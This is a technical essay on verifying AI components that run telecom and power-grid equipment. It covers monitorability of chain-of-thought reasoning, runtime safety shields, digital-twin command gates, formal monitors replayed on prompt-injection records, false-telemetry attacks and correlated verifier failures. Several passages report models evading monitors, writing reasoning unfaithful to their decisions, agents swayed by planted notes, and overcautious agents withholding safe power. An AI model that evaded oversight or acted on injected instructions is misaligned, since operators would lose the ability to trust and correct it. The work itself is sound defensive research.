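| Guards, gates, planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The improvement from zero to eight out of ten is weak evidence for verification. The second pass of the version that scored eight reproduced the first exactly, so the result amounts to four questions out of five, counted twice. Afoud and Wu also concede that the guards alone might explain why the agent stopped looping. No version gave a confident wrong answer, which is the case a network operator would worry about most, so the pilot couldn't test whether the verifiers would catch one.

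The comparison between gates and judges is more informative, though only suggestive. Gates rejected 24 results, which led to 8 corrected answers. Judges rejected 3 results, which led to 1 corrected answer. The judge for plans rejected all five plans it saw, with an objection that no plan could have met. The only useful catch by a judge was an answer that consisted of a placeholder, and a gate for that took three lines of code. Afoud and Wu suggest using judges during development, turning their recurring catches into gates, and keeping judges at runtime for questions of meaning. This would suit an operator because gates take almost no time to run and always give the same verdict on the same input.

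Planning made the results worse. One of the 12 runs that carried out a plan was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without a plan. Afoud and Wu take this as a sign that an agent shouldn't have a planning level unless a verifier checks it. But the plans also split a budget of 12 steps into portions of about three, which might be enough to explain the failures.

### When the verifier sees only a shortened record

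All these checks assume that the verifier has the whole record, and in practice it may not. An agent can call a composite tool that hides its inner operations, delegate part of the task to another agent, or drop old history to save space. The Singapore rApp, for example, could replace hundreds of handover log entries with the line "handovers analysed: excessive". Then the verifier could no longer check the claim that the signals differed by less than 1 dB.

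Sheshanarayana and Goli measured how much this matters. They took finished runs from four collections of agent records and showed a verifier each run in full and in shortened form, changing nothing else. Verdicts that had been correct on the full record became wrong or went missing in 31.0% of cases with composite tools, 30.9% with delegation and 20.3% with shortened history.

The verifier's instructions affected how it failed. These are the figures for composite tools:

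| How the verifier judged | Correct verdict became wrong | Correct verdict went missing |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| After listing its evidence | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| After listing its evidence and reviewing its own verdict | 9.4% | 39.9% |

In gating mode, a missing verdict would normally trigger the fallback, while a wrong verdict could let a bad decision through. Listing the evidence first is therefore safer, but the network would lose the AI component's help much more often.

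Giving the verifier the missing parts of the record restored 85.5% of the lost verdicts and caused the loss of only 5.2% of those that had survived. In a smaller test, exact records restored between 74% and 83% of the lost verdicts, while asking again with the same shortened record restored between 23% and 33%. Some of the lost verdicts were therefore probably unstable to begin with, so the losses attributed to shortening are probably slightly overstated. An operator should keep the complete log of every tool call, including those of delegated agents, and let the verifier retrieve it. None of the four collections comes from a network or a grid.

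### Does the text describe the actual reasoning?

A component could pass every check described so far with an explanation that had nothing to do with its decision. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews how they test this. One group cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after such changes, the model probably didn't depend on the text. Others put a hint in the question and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Faithfulness varied across these studies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. In one comparison, models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others.

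An operator can run a version of the hint test on a closed model. Suppose the model blames the antenna tilt in 50 of 100 runs of an ambiguous case. The operator then adds "night shift suspects the tilt" to the fault ticket, and the number rises to 80. The note must have changed the outcome in about 30 runs. If the written reasoning almost never mentions the note, it leaves out something that affected the model's answer.

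Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, argue that complete faithfulness is more than an overseer needs. They propose to measure *monitorability*: how accurately a monitor can predict a specific property of the model's behaviour from what it sees. Their score is

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that detects 80% of the cases where a hint influenced the answer and clears 95% of the others scores 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25. The evaluations included hint tests, problems with only a few possible solution methods, and tasks whose outcome shows what the model did. For instance, if a coding task is impossible and the tests still pass, the model must have cheated.

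They found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and monitorability was generally quite low when the reasoning was short. A monitor that saw only the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reported high scores for several frontier models on legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). The paper presents these measures as a complement to tests with deliberately evasive models. A model could score well on both measures by writing a complete and readable argument that it hadn't used to reach its output.

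The most recent evidence is less favourable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results under ordinary conditions from Guan and colleagues' tests. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out the evidence a monitor needs, and Astra more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When the two models' reasoning was equally long, the gap mostly closed at longer lengths. It remained on two sets of tasks, where a change to the input shifted Astra's answers but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the change. OpenAI also reports that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to.

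Monitors given only Astra's actions and final answers did better than they had with Sol. OpenAI attributes this partly to more open disclosure in the final answers of what had influenced them, and partly to quirks of the tests. Monitors given everything generally did worse.

### How much the text can support

The case for using written reasoning as evidence is that every other source is also incomplete. Guan and colleagues point out that actions and activations also show only part of what a model does. Even in the tests of Astra, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to actions. If a component writes that it skipped a required check, the operator should investigate even if the rest of the text is unfaithful.

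The opposing case is that written reasoning may not stay monitorable. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that a 2025 paper co-authored by several OpenAI researchers called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight. That year, Guan and colleagues saw no particular reason to worry about the trends they had measured, but they listed several ways monitorability might fall, including training that rewards brevity. Monitorability fell the next year, so a safety claim based on tests of Sol would not have held for Astra. An operator who received the newer model in an update might have noticed only that the explanations had become shorter. OpenAI says it won't accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate that its models are aligned, but it hasn't published the limit. It also says that auditing methods need to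 go beyond written reasoning.

A hypothetical example shows how such a decline weakens an operator's evidence. Suppose 2% of decisions rest on something they shouldn't, and a monitor that reads the text catches 70% of these and clears 95% of the rest. A flag then raises the probability of a fault from 2% to 22%, and a clean result lowers it to 0.6%. If the monitor catches only 40% after an update, the probability of a fault after a flag is 14%, which still justifies an engineer's review. The probability after a clean result doubles to 1.3%, but the operator can't see this change from the result itself.

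So both sides seem right about different uses. Suspicious text is a good reason to raise an alert even if the monitor misses a lot, but finding none is a poor reason to approve an action.

An operator who wants to use the written reasoning for alerts should first find out whether the provider returns the original text or a summary, which leaves some of it out. The operator should then choose a setting that produces longer reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing in total. The verifier should label a decision with empty or very short reasoning "not audited". The operator also needs to repeat the hint tests for every new version, so the contract should require the provider to give notice of changes.

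An operator who considers the model's written reasoning too unstable has to base approval on checks that don't depend on it, such as the tool records, the predicates and the predicted effect on the network. The component may then act alone only where those checks cover the action, and a person decides the rest. This gives up some of the benefit of AI, but it is still the more defensible basis for approval when a closed model controls equipment directly.

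In either case, the operator should keep the verifier's verdicts out of the vendor's training data. Guan and colleagues deliberately made models harder to monitor by training them with rewards based on their written reasoning. A vendor that trained a component to produce explanations the verifier accepts could do the same by accident, and the component's decisions might not improve.

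## Can the verifier check the consequences of a decision instead?

A power grid responds to a switching command the same way whatever the component's reasons for it. A verifier can therefore ignore the reasoning and test whether each proposed action is safe. This consequence check predicts or observes the action's effect on the infrastructure and compares it with fixed limits. It needs neither activations nor written reasoning, so it works for closed models and for the tree-based and reinforcement-learning components that Jiang and colleagues exclude from their audit.

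### A trusted monitor for an untrusted controller

The idea comes from control engineering. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash without needing to know why the aircraft was diving, rolled the wings level and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

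Hobbs and colleagues call the general design runtime assurance. A primary controller, which can be a person or a program, proposes an input. A separate mechanism lets the input through if it is safe and otherwise changes it as little as possible.

The simplex architecture is one way to check the consequences of a decision. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it as a simple safe controller, a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor has to switch early enough, so *Certified Control* (2021) defines a recovery region, the set of states from which the safe controller can always keep the system within its limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall, but the brakes can no longer stop it in time, so a monitor that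 only tested for contact would react too late.

Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the safe backup controller works. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with checks at runtime, so even the backup can be a neural network. Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a shield needs only the controller's observed inputs and outputs, the safety rules, and an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. The paper describes needing this model as the method's main downside.

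The auditor has to repeat the internal audit after every update of the component, whereas Hobbs and colleagues note that with runtime assurance, engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when the primary controller changes. Engineers do have to update the mechanism when the infrastructure changes, for example when the grid gets a new line. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the mechanism is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

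### A shield for a simulated grid

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) puts a shield between a learned controller and a simulated grid. Before each action, the shield simulates the next step and rejects the action if any line would exceed its limit. It then searches a short list of corrective actions for a safe one that differs from the proposal in as few controls as possible. This search goes beyond the role of a verifier, because the shield chooses an action and could choose a bad one.

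Without planned disturbances, the learned controller kept the grid running for an average of 164.3 steps out of a possible 200. With the shield, the average rose to 187.6. A baseline called "random safe" averaged only 102.1 steps. This is presumably the variant Malik describes that combines random actions with a shield. If so, checking one step ahead was not enough to keep the grid running, probably because a series of acceptable actions can lead to a state in which a small rise in demand causes an overload.

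### TwinGridShield, step by step

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, applies a consequence check to language-model agents that propose grid commands. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so every command has to go through the check:

1. The agent fills in one of four typed commands: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the demand at one point (load shedding), or do nothing. A program checks the required fields, the identifiers and the numeric ranges.
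2. A network twin applies the command to a read-only copy of the current grid state and predicts the resulting flows.
3. The program checks that no part of the grid has become an island, that every line and generator stays within its limits, and that load shedding stays within its budgets, including one for critical customers.
4. If every condition holds, the system releases the command. Otherwise it does nothing to the grid and sends the list of violated limits to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

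The twin uses DC power flow, a simplified model in which the power on a line is

*f* = *b*(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)

Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the voltage angles at the two ends of the line, and *b* is its susceptance, a measure of how readily it carries power. The twin finds the angles at which the flows match generation and demand at every connection point, or bus, by solving a set of linear equations, which a computer can do quickly. The model leaves out voltage levels and reactive power.

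Suppose two identical lines, each rated at 81 MW, supply a town that uses 120 MW, so each carries 60 MW. The agent receives a forged work order to open one of them. The command has the right format, but the twin predicts 120 MW on the remaining line, so the system blocks it. At night, when the town uses 70 MW, the same command would pass.

The release rule can block commands that would help in an emergency. If a line is at 120% of its rating, a command that would bring it down to 105% still leaves it over the limit, so the system blocks the command and the line stays at 120% until the operator acts. A rule that compared each command with doing nothing would avoid this.

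### Why zero unsafe releases proves little

Rafy tested the system on the IEEE 14-bus grid, a standard test case with five generators and 20 lines. A random program, rather than a language model, imitated an agent under attack and chose an unsafe command with a probability of 84%. In 500 trials, it proposed 421 unsafe commands.

| Check before release | Unsafe commands released |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
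| Format only | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

TwinGridShield also blocked none of the safe commands. The median check took 0.18 milliseconds, and 95% of checks took 0.44 milliseconds or less. A check would take longer on a national grid, which has far more than 14 buses.

Rafy labelled the commands as safe or unsafe using the same DC model, grid state, line ratings and limits that the check uses, so a correct program had to score zero, however badly the model described a real grid. The result therefore provides no evidence about physical safety. The test could have exposed a programming error, and Rafy presents it as a test of whether the program implements its rule correctly. The text filter's score also depends on the design of the test, because two of the four simulated kinds of attack contained none of the phrases the filter looked for.

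In a second, more informative experiment, Rafy left the check unchanged but judged its decisions against a grid that differed from the model. In one version, the real load at each bus differed from the measured load by a random amount up to a maximum. In the other, every line's real rating was lower than the modelled one.

| Size of the error | Unsafe commands accepted, wrong loads | Unsafe commands accepted, ratings too high |
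|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

In the town example, either error leads to a wrong approval. The twin predicts 70 MW on the remaining line, below its modelled rating of 81 MW. If the town uses 20% more than the meters show, the line carries 84 MW. If the line's real rating is 20% lower than the modelled one, it can carry only 64.8 MW. Either way, the line is overloaded. Wrong ratings are more harmful because they all err in the same direction, while random load errors partly cancel out.

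An operator could add a safety margin. With ratings 20% below the modelled ones, the check would match the real grid in the last row again, and the 30.09% would fall to zero. But if the modelled ratings were correct, the check would block the night-time command unnecessarily. Rafy observed no wrongly blocked commands in either version. For the ratings, this was inevitable, because a flow that is safe on a weaker line is also safe on a stronger one.

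The percentages may not apply to other grids. The test case has no suitable line ratings, so Rafy set each line's rating to 1.35 times its normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was higher. A grid with more spare capacity would probably have fewer borderline commands.

The check also covers only the state right after the action. With one line open, the town depends entirely on the other, and a single fault would cut it off. Grid operators normally want the system to survive the loss of any one component. Rafy lists contingency analysis, which tests for this, as future work, along with voltage limits and dynamic stability. Until the twin includes them, it checks only steady flows before a command is released.

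### Checking the result after the change

A verifier can avoid errors in prediction by waiting until the change has happened and then observing the network. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) present EvidenceNet, which does this for computer networks where each agent may configure only one router. Such an agent can't confirm the overall result. For example, two neighbouring routers exchange routes only if each has recognised the other, and each agent sees only its own side.

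The operator first writes a completion contract, a list of the observations that together establish the intended result. Each entry states which router to query, which command to run there, and what the answer must contain. After the change, trusted software collects the answers and records where and when it obtained them. A counter goes up with every successful configuration command, and any answer collected before the latest command counts as stale. The software accepts the change as complete only if

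- every observation on the list is present, current and from the right router;
- the answers meet their conditions and agree with each other where they should;
- a language-model verifier finds that the evidence supports every entry.

The language model can veto a change but can't approve one that fails a fixed rule. It is there to find defects that the rules don't cover.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on small networks of real routing software. They first tested whether evidence collected after a change helps to tell success from failure. They replayed 45 recorded command sequences, of which 32 produced the intended network and 13 didn't. EvidenceNet's decision was right in all 45 cases. A baseline that had only the command records refused all 45, because a record that a router accepted a command doesn't establish what the network did next. EvidenceNet's result is stronger than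 Rafy's zero because a separate program checked the running network. But Zhang and colleagues wrote both the contracts and that program's checks for their own tasks, so a requirement they had overlooked could be missing from both.

The second question was whether the rules about source and freshness work. In 27 cases, the evidence looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, belonged to another request, or dated from before a fault. A baseline that checked only the content accepted all 27, and EvidenceNet rejected them all. In 18 of these cases the network was actually fine, so the operator would have had to collect the evidence again. That extra work seems reasonable, because nobody could have known from the evidence that the network was fine.

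To answer the third question, Zhang and colleagues tested the language-model verifier on 24 sets of evidence with a visible defect that the fixed rules didn't cover, such as an observation that a later one contradicted, or a summary presented as raw router output. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each approved all 24 in all three attempts. A simple program written for the four kinds of defect in the test caught all of them, but it would not catch other kinds, as the language model was supposed to. Stronger models might do better, but Zhang and colleagues call the verifier's benefit unproven.

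Finally, they tested whether the failed observations help agents repair a fault. The agents fixed all nine faulty networks with one round of repair, and none recovered without it. However, every repair sent commands to all three routers when only one was at fault. Power-system faults may be harder to repair. Rojas and colleagues report that their grid agent, which uses a trusted solver to check its fixes, repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced the total number of violations by 52.3%.

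EvidenceNet can't prevent the harm a change does in its first seconds, but it can stop the next step, such as removing the backup route before the new one works. This approach suits changes that an operator can reverse. If a command could black out a town, the operator needs a prediction of its effects before releasing it.

### Monitoring sequences of actions

An agent could disconnect 5% of a hospital's supply ten times in a row. If the check compares each command separately with the budget, all ten may pass. To catch this, the verifier has to track the whole sequence.

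Koohestani's AgentGuard, the probabilistic monitor from the first section, checks the consequences of an agent's decisions with a Markov decision process. In the software-repair example, the agent searches the code after 75% of its hypotheses and looks for similar function calls after the other 25%. The model also gives the expected number of steps until the run ends, and a very high number suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop.

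A small invented example shows how such a calculation looks ahead. Suppose the records show that when a line is heavily loaded, an agent relieves it in the next step 80% of the time, does nothing 15% of the time, and overloads it 5% of the time. The probability *p* that an overload comes before relief is

*p* = 0.05 + 0.15*p*

so *p* is about 5.9%. This is higher than the 5% risk in the next step alone, because doing nothing leaves the agent in the same risky state.

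Koohestani gives no detection or false-alarm rates for AgentGuard. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements for a similar system that intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In seven simulated driving scenarios, the least strict threshold gave a warning between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, and a warning at the low end of that range is useless. For simulated household robots, adding a warning to the agent's instructions reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the robots still completed 80.4% of the tasks that they completed without a monitor. A stricter version that halted the robot reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the robots completed fewer tasks than with the warning.

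These probabilities come from past behaviour, so an updated agent needs new records. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs for each driving scenario, far fewer than a statistical guarantee would require. The monitor added about 100 milliseconds per check for driving and less than 50 for the robots. These delays could fit within the one second at the slow end of an xApp's range, but not within the ten milliseconds at the fast end.

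### Formal rules on recorded attacks

A formal monitor checks a sequence against explicit rules instead of learned probabilities. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on recorded agent runs published by other researchers. AgentDojo contains runs in which an attacker planted instructions in material the agent read. STAC contains chains of individually harmless tool calls that end in a harmful one. R-Judge contains records labelled safe or unsafe.

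They wrote five general rules in temporal logic, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: destroying data, removing a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its configuration. They also wrote narrower rules, including one for banking that flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared in the account's records.

| Rule | Recorded runs | Attacks or unsafe runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
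|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules | AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Five general rules | STAC | 71.8% | none in the collection |
| Five general rules | R-Judge | 23.6% | 16.3% |
| Approval for every transfer | AgentDojo, banking | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payee must be known | AgentDojo, banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |

An operator could not use the general rules in gating mode, since they would interrupt more than a quarter of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues recommend them only for selecting runs that a person should review. The rules also fired before the harmful call in only 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, so the monitor would have had to block the call immediately. No rule fired in the remaining 29.9%.

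The high false-alarm rate comes mainly from the records, because AgentDojo agents receive one instruction and then work alone, so no run contains an approval. A rule that requires approval before a transfer flags every transfer and would work no better than a list of risky tool names. In τ-bench, the agent has to ask the user before it changes anything, and 52.5% of the runs contain an explicit approval before a change. However, τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't provide a detection rate.

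These results may therefore understate what formal rules could do in a network that logs approvals and times. The Singapore rApp already works this way, with an operator approving each configuration change. But a log is useful only if an attacker can't write to it. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that made the attacker's account look like a known payee, the banking rule missed 94% of the transfers it had flagged before. They then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent itself had requested. This stopped all the planted lines without changing the detection or false-alarm rate. A grid or network log would need the same link between each value and the query that produced it.

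The study only replayed finished runs, so it can't show what an agent would try after a monitor blocked its first attempt.

### What each kind of check misses

The invented handover component from the first section, which ignores the neighbouring cell, illustrates the difference. In the coverage hole, it moves a phone from −112 dBm to −115 dBm. A twin that predicts signal strength would show this drop, and the verifier could block the move. Next to the new small cell, the component keeps the phone at −85 dBm although −78 dBm is available. That connection is still good, so a check for unsafe states would not flag the decision. At the edge of a cell, the component makes the right decision, so no consequence check could find a fault.

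Other faults are visible only in their consequences:

| Situation | Consequence check | Reasoning check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct handover by a component that ignored the neighbour | passes | an internal audit may flag the shortcut |
| Handover that follows the A3 rule into a full cell | can block it, if the twin includes cell load | passes |
| Load shedding that stays within its budget but that nobody needed | passes | may flag the missing justification |
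| Switching command that pushes a voltage out of range | passes if the twin uses DC power flow | passes unless a rule covers voltage |

Rafy acknowledges the problem in the third row, which is that the check can't determine whether an operator's objective is legitimate. A manipulated agent that stays inside every limit can still do harm, for instance by cutting off customers a little at a time. False measurements can mislead both kinds of check at once.

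Power grid operators should probably build the consequence check first, because the physical limits are known, trusted solvers exist, and the check covers any type of component. The case is weaker for mobile networks, where a digital twin would have to predict radio signals and the movement of phones within a second. None of these studies tested one that does.

Checking consequences can give early warning of a fault. Malik records how often the shield rejects an action and how close the most heavily loaded line is to its limit. If rejections become more frequent or the line gets closer to its limit, the operator can investigate before anything fails, without access to activations. Jiang and colleagues argue that testing outputs finds a fault only after it has caused harm, while an internal audit can find it earlier. That is too pessimistic about consequence checks, although their warning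 signs do appear only once the component's decisions have become worse.

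## When the verifier and the component agree, what does that prove?

Suppose the town with two supply lines uses 120 MW, but false data put its demand at 70 MW. The AI component proposes to open one line. The network twin starts from the same false data, so the verifier agrees with the component and approves the command. The remaining line, rated at 81 MW, then has to carry 120 MW.

Their agreement is evidence of safety only to the extent that they can fail separately. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for this. If the component misses a fault with probability *p*₁, the verifier misses it with probability *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

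P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If the verifier and the component each miss 5% of faults, and their misses are independent (correlation *ρ* = 0), 0.25% of faults get past both. At *ρ* = 0.5, 2.6% do, about ten times as many. At *ρ* = 1, both miss the same 5%, so the verifier adds nothing. An operator who knows only the two miss rates can't tell which of these cases applies.

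In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when several parts fail for the same reason, and the beta factor is the share of a part's failures that have a shared cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta factor to AI auditors. They calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. However, they had to assume the main inputs, including a beta factor of 0.9 for an auditor from the same model family, so the figure is only illustrative.

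### Data, models and specifications in common

The town is an example of *shared data*. The component and the twin both work correctly, but the data they read is wrong. The wrong line ratings in Rafy's test showed that this can happen without an attacker.

A verifier and a component that share a model or training can make the same mistake even with perfect data. Suppose a grid assistant and the judge that reviews it both run on a language model that tends to treat a line rating in MVA as if it were in MW. A rating in MVA limits real and reactive power together, so a line that carries 80 MW can exceed a rating of 81 MVA. The assistant and the judge both miss the overload. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier for tool-using agents that is deliberately matched to the agent's vendor and tier, for example Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both, so that the results can't be due to a stronger model. That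 makes sense in an experiment, but an operator has no reason to copy it.

With *a shared specification*, the component and the verifier have the same fault in their rule. Suppose someone typed ">=" instead of ">" in the A3 predicate, and the vendor used that predicate to label its training data. The component then learned to hand phones over when the neighbour is at exactly −94 dBm, and a verifier with the same predicate approves those handovers. Better measurements or a different model wouldn't reveal the mistake.

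Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. None of the scales covers a shared specification, so an operator would have to assess that separately.

### A solar feeder with false telemetry

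The most direct test of shared data is Xia's *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (November 2026). It uses a simulation of the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard test model of a local distribution grid, with 26 solar installations. Solar installations raise the local voltage, so the operator sometimes caps their output. In the test, an agent asks to lift the caps for a few installations. The request is unsafe if it would push the voltage anywhere above 1.05 per unit (5% above nominal). Xia generated 1,654 requests that would bring the highest voltage to just below or just above this limit.

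The gate works like Rafy's TwinGridShield, but with a more complete AC model that includes voltage. It starts from a state estimate, which is the set of voltages that best fits the available measurements, load forecasts and network records. Bad-data tests flag measurements that don't fit the estimate. If they flag none and the predicted voltage stays within the limit, the gate approves the request.

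With correct data, this gate approved 3% of the unsafe requests and rejected 3% of the safe ones. Xia then let a simulated attacker falsify the telemetry that reaches the operator through the cloud services of solar equipment vendors. A feeder has few other sensors to check this telemetry against, so the false data shifted the estimate with little effect on the bad-data tests, and the gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests.

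During an attack, an approval from such a gate is very weak evidence that a request is safe. If one request in ten is unsafe and the gate approves 97% of the safe ones, an approval based on correct data lowers the probability that the request is unsafe from 10% to 0.3%. Under attack, an approval lowers that probability only to 9.8%.

### Checking the claim against other meters

Xia's alternative gate also reads customers' smart meters, which the attacker doesn't control. It picks four points where the twin predicts the largest voltage rise and tests at each one whether

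meter reading + predicted rise ≤ 1.05

It can then apply a quarter or half of the request as a probe and compare the real change in voltage with the predicted one.

The operator could instead feed the same four readings into the state estimate. An invented example shows why that helps much less:

| Starting point | Voltage before | Rise | Voltage after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real grid | 1.042 | 0.012 | 1.054 | unsafe |
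| Estimate from false telemetry | 1.034 | 0.012 | 1.046 | approve |
| Same estimate with meter readings added | 1.035 | 0.012 | 1.047 | approve |
| Meter reading alone | 1.041 | 0.012 | 1.053 | reject |

The estimator fits all its measurements together and treats the false readings as about as accurate as the genuine ones. In Xia's tests, the genuine readings removed a median of only 16% of the attacker's shift. In the direct check, the false telemetry has no such influence on the starting voltage.

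A phase-label error is an accidental mistake in the records of which of the three phases an installation is connected to.

| Gate | Unsafe approved, false telemetry | Unsafe approved, phase-label error | Safe rejected, correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin with bad-data tests | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Same, after asking for the telemetry again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
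| Smart meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Claim re-checked with smart meters | 3.2% | 28% | 21% |
| Claim re-checked, then probe | 3.1% | 12% | 22% |

The 95% and the 3.1% come from 147 unsafe requests, so the real rate for the last gate could plausibly be between 1.3% and 7.3%. The 22% comes from safe requests that were all within 1% of the limit, where a meter that reads slightly high can cause a rejection. The meter check rejected only about 1% of the safe requests that stayed at least 0.75% below the limit.

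Xia also adjusted the gates to reject about the same share of safe requests. The direct check then approved 8.4% of the unsafe requests, while the estimator with the same four readings approved 31.9%. An estimator that gave all vendor telemetry very little weight did almost as well as the direct check, approving 10.4%, and did better when the attacker controlled only one group of installations. But to use it, the operator would have to know in advance which source to distrust.

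The phase-label results show a limit of the smart meters. Their readings are independent of the vendors' telemetry, but interpreting them depends on the operator's records of which phase each meter is on. The twin relies on the same records, so an error in them can make both the twin and the interpretation of the readings wrong.

### When the attacker knows the gate

Xia next tailored the attacks to each gate and tested them on new requests, 143 of which were unsafe. The independent gate at first approved 87% of the unsafe requests. Its meter readings were sound, but the predicted rise still depended on the vendors' telemetry, so an attacker could make the rise look smaller than it was. Xia prevented this by calculating the rise from the limits the operator had set.

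After this change, attacks fitted to the independent gate got 20% of the unsafe requests through, compared with 78% for attacks fitted to the estimator with the same meters. Most of the unsafe requests that the independent gate approved would exceed the limit only slightly. Among requests that would exceed it by more than 0.5%, the gate approved 1.7% and the estimator approved 43%. The 20% figure could be higher with a stronger attacker, because this one chose from only 18 prepared attacks for each request. The study covers only one simulated feeder.

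### Do agents check without being told?

So far, a program had made the requests. Xia also put three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, in the agent's place. They had tools to run the estimate, use the twin, read smart meters and apply a probe. Xia hypothesized that they would fail like the first gate because they saw the same false estimate.

The agents read the smart meters in 89% to 100% of the runs without any instruction to verify. When the readings contradicted the estimate, they reduced, rejected or escalated the request. None of their 174 decisions on unsafe requests under attack led to a violation, whereas a script that trusted the estimate carried out every one of those requests. But the agents were overcautious, releasing 68% to 76% of the power they could have released safely, compared with 96% for the script behind the independent gate.

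The test made checking easy, since the tools labelled every result with its source and one of them listed the available meters. An agent whose tools return only the estimate would have nothing to compare it with. The habit of checking was also fragile. When Xia inserted a note calling verification unnecessary, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. The independent gate outside the agents would have blocked all three approvals.

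Another experiment separated the decision to check from the quality of the check. Haiku and Sonnet received the independent gate as a tool. In one version they could ignore it, and in the other the grid carried out only what the tool approved.

| Agent | Used the checker when optional | Violations when optional | Violations when mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
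| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| Script that never checks | 0% | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

The requirement did not reduce violations for the Claude models, and the small increases are well within chance. These models were already using the checker, and all but one of their violations came from actions it had approved, mostly when the records contained phase-label errors. The other violation occurred when the checker's own probe went slightly over the limit. For the script, the requirement prevented all 72 violations, but it also stopped every release, because the script never submitted anything for approval.

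A mandatory check protects the operator against a component that never runs the checker or stops running it, perhaps after an update. It can't fix a checker that makes mistakes. An operator who sees violations even though the component regularly uses the checker should spend money on the records and meters before adding more enforcement.

### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Even with good, independent data, two systems can make the same mistake. Software engineers once hoped to avoid this through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority's output. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

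Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each had to pass 200 tests before the experiment. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference program.

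Six programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, one condition required programmers to test whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

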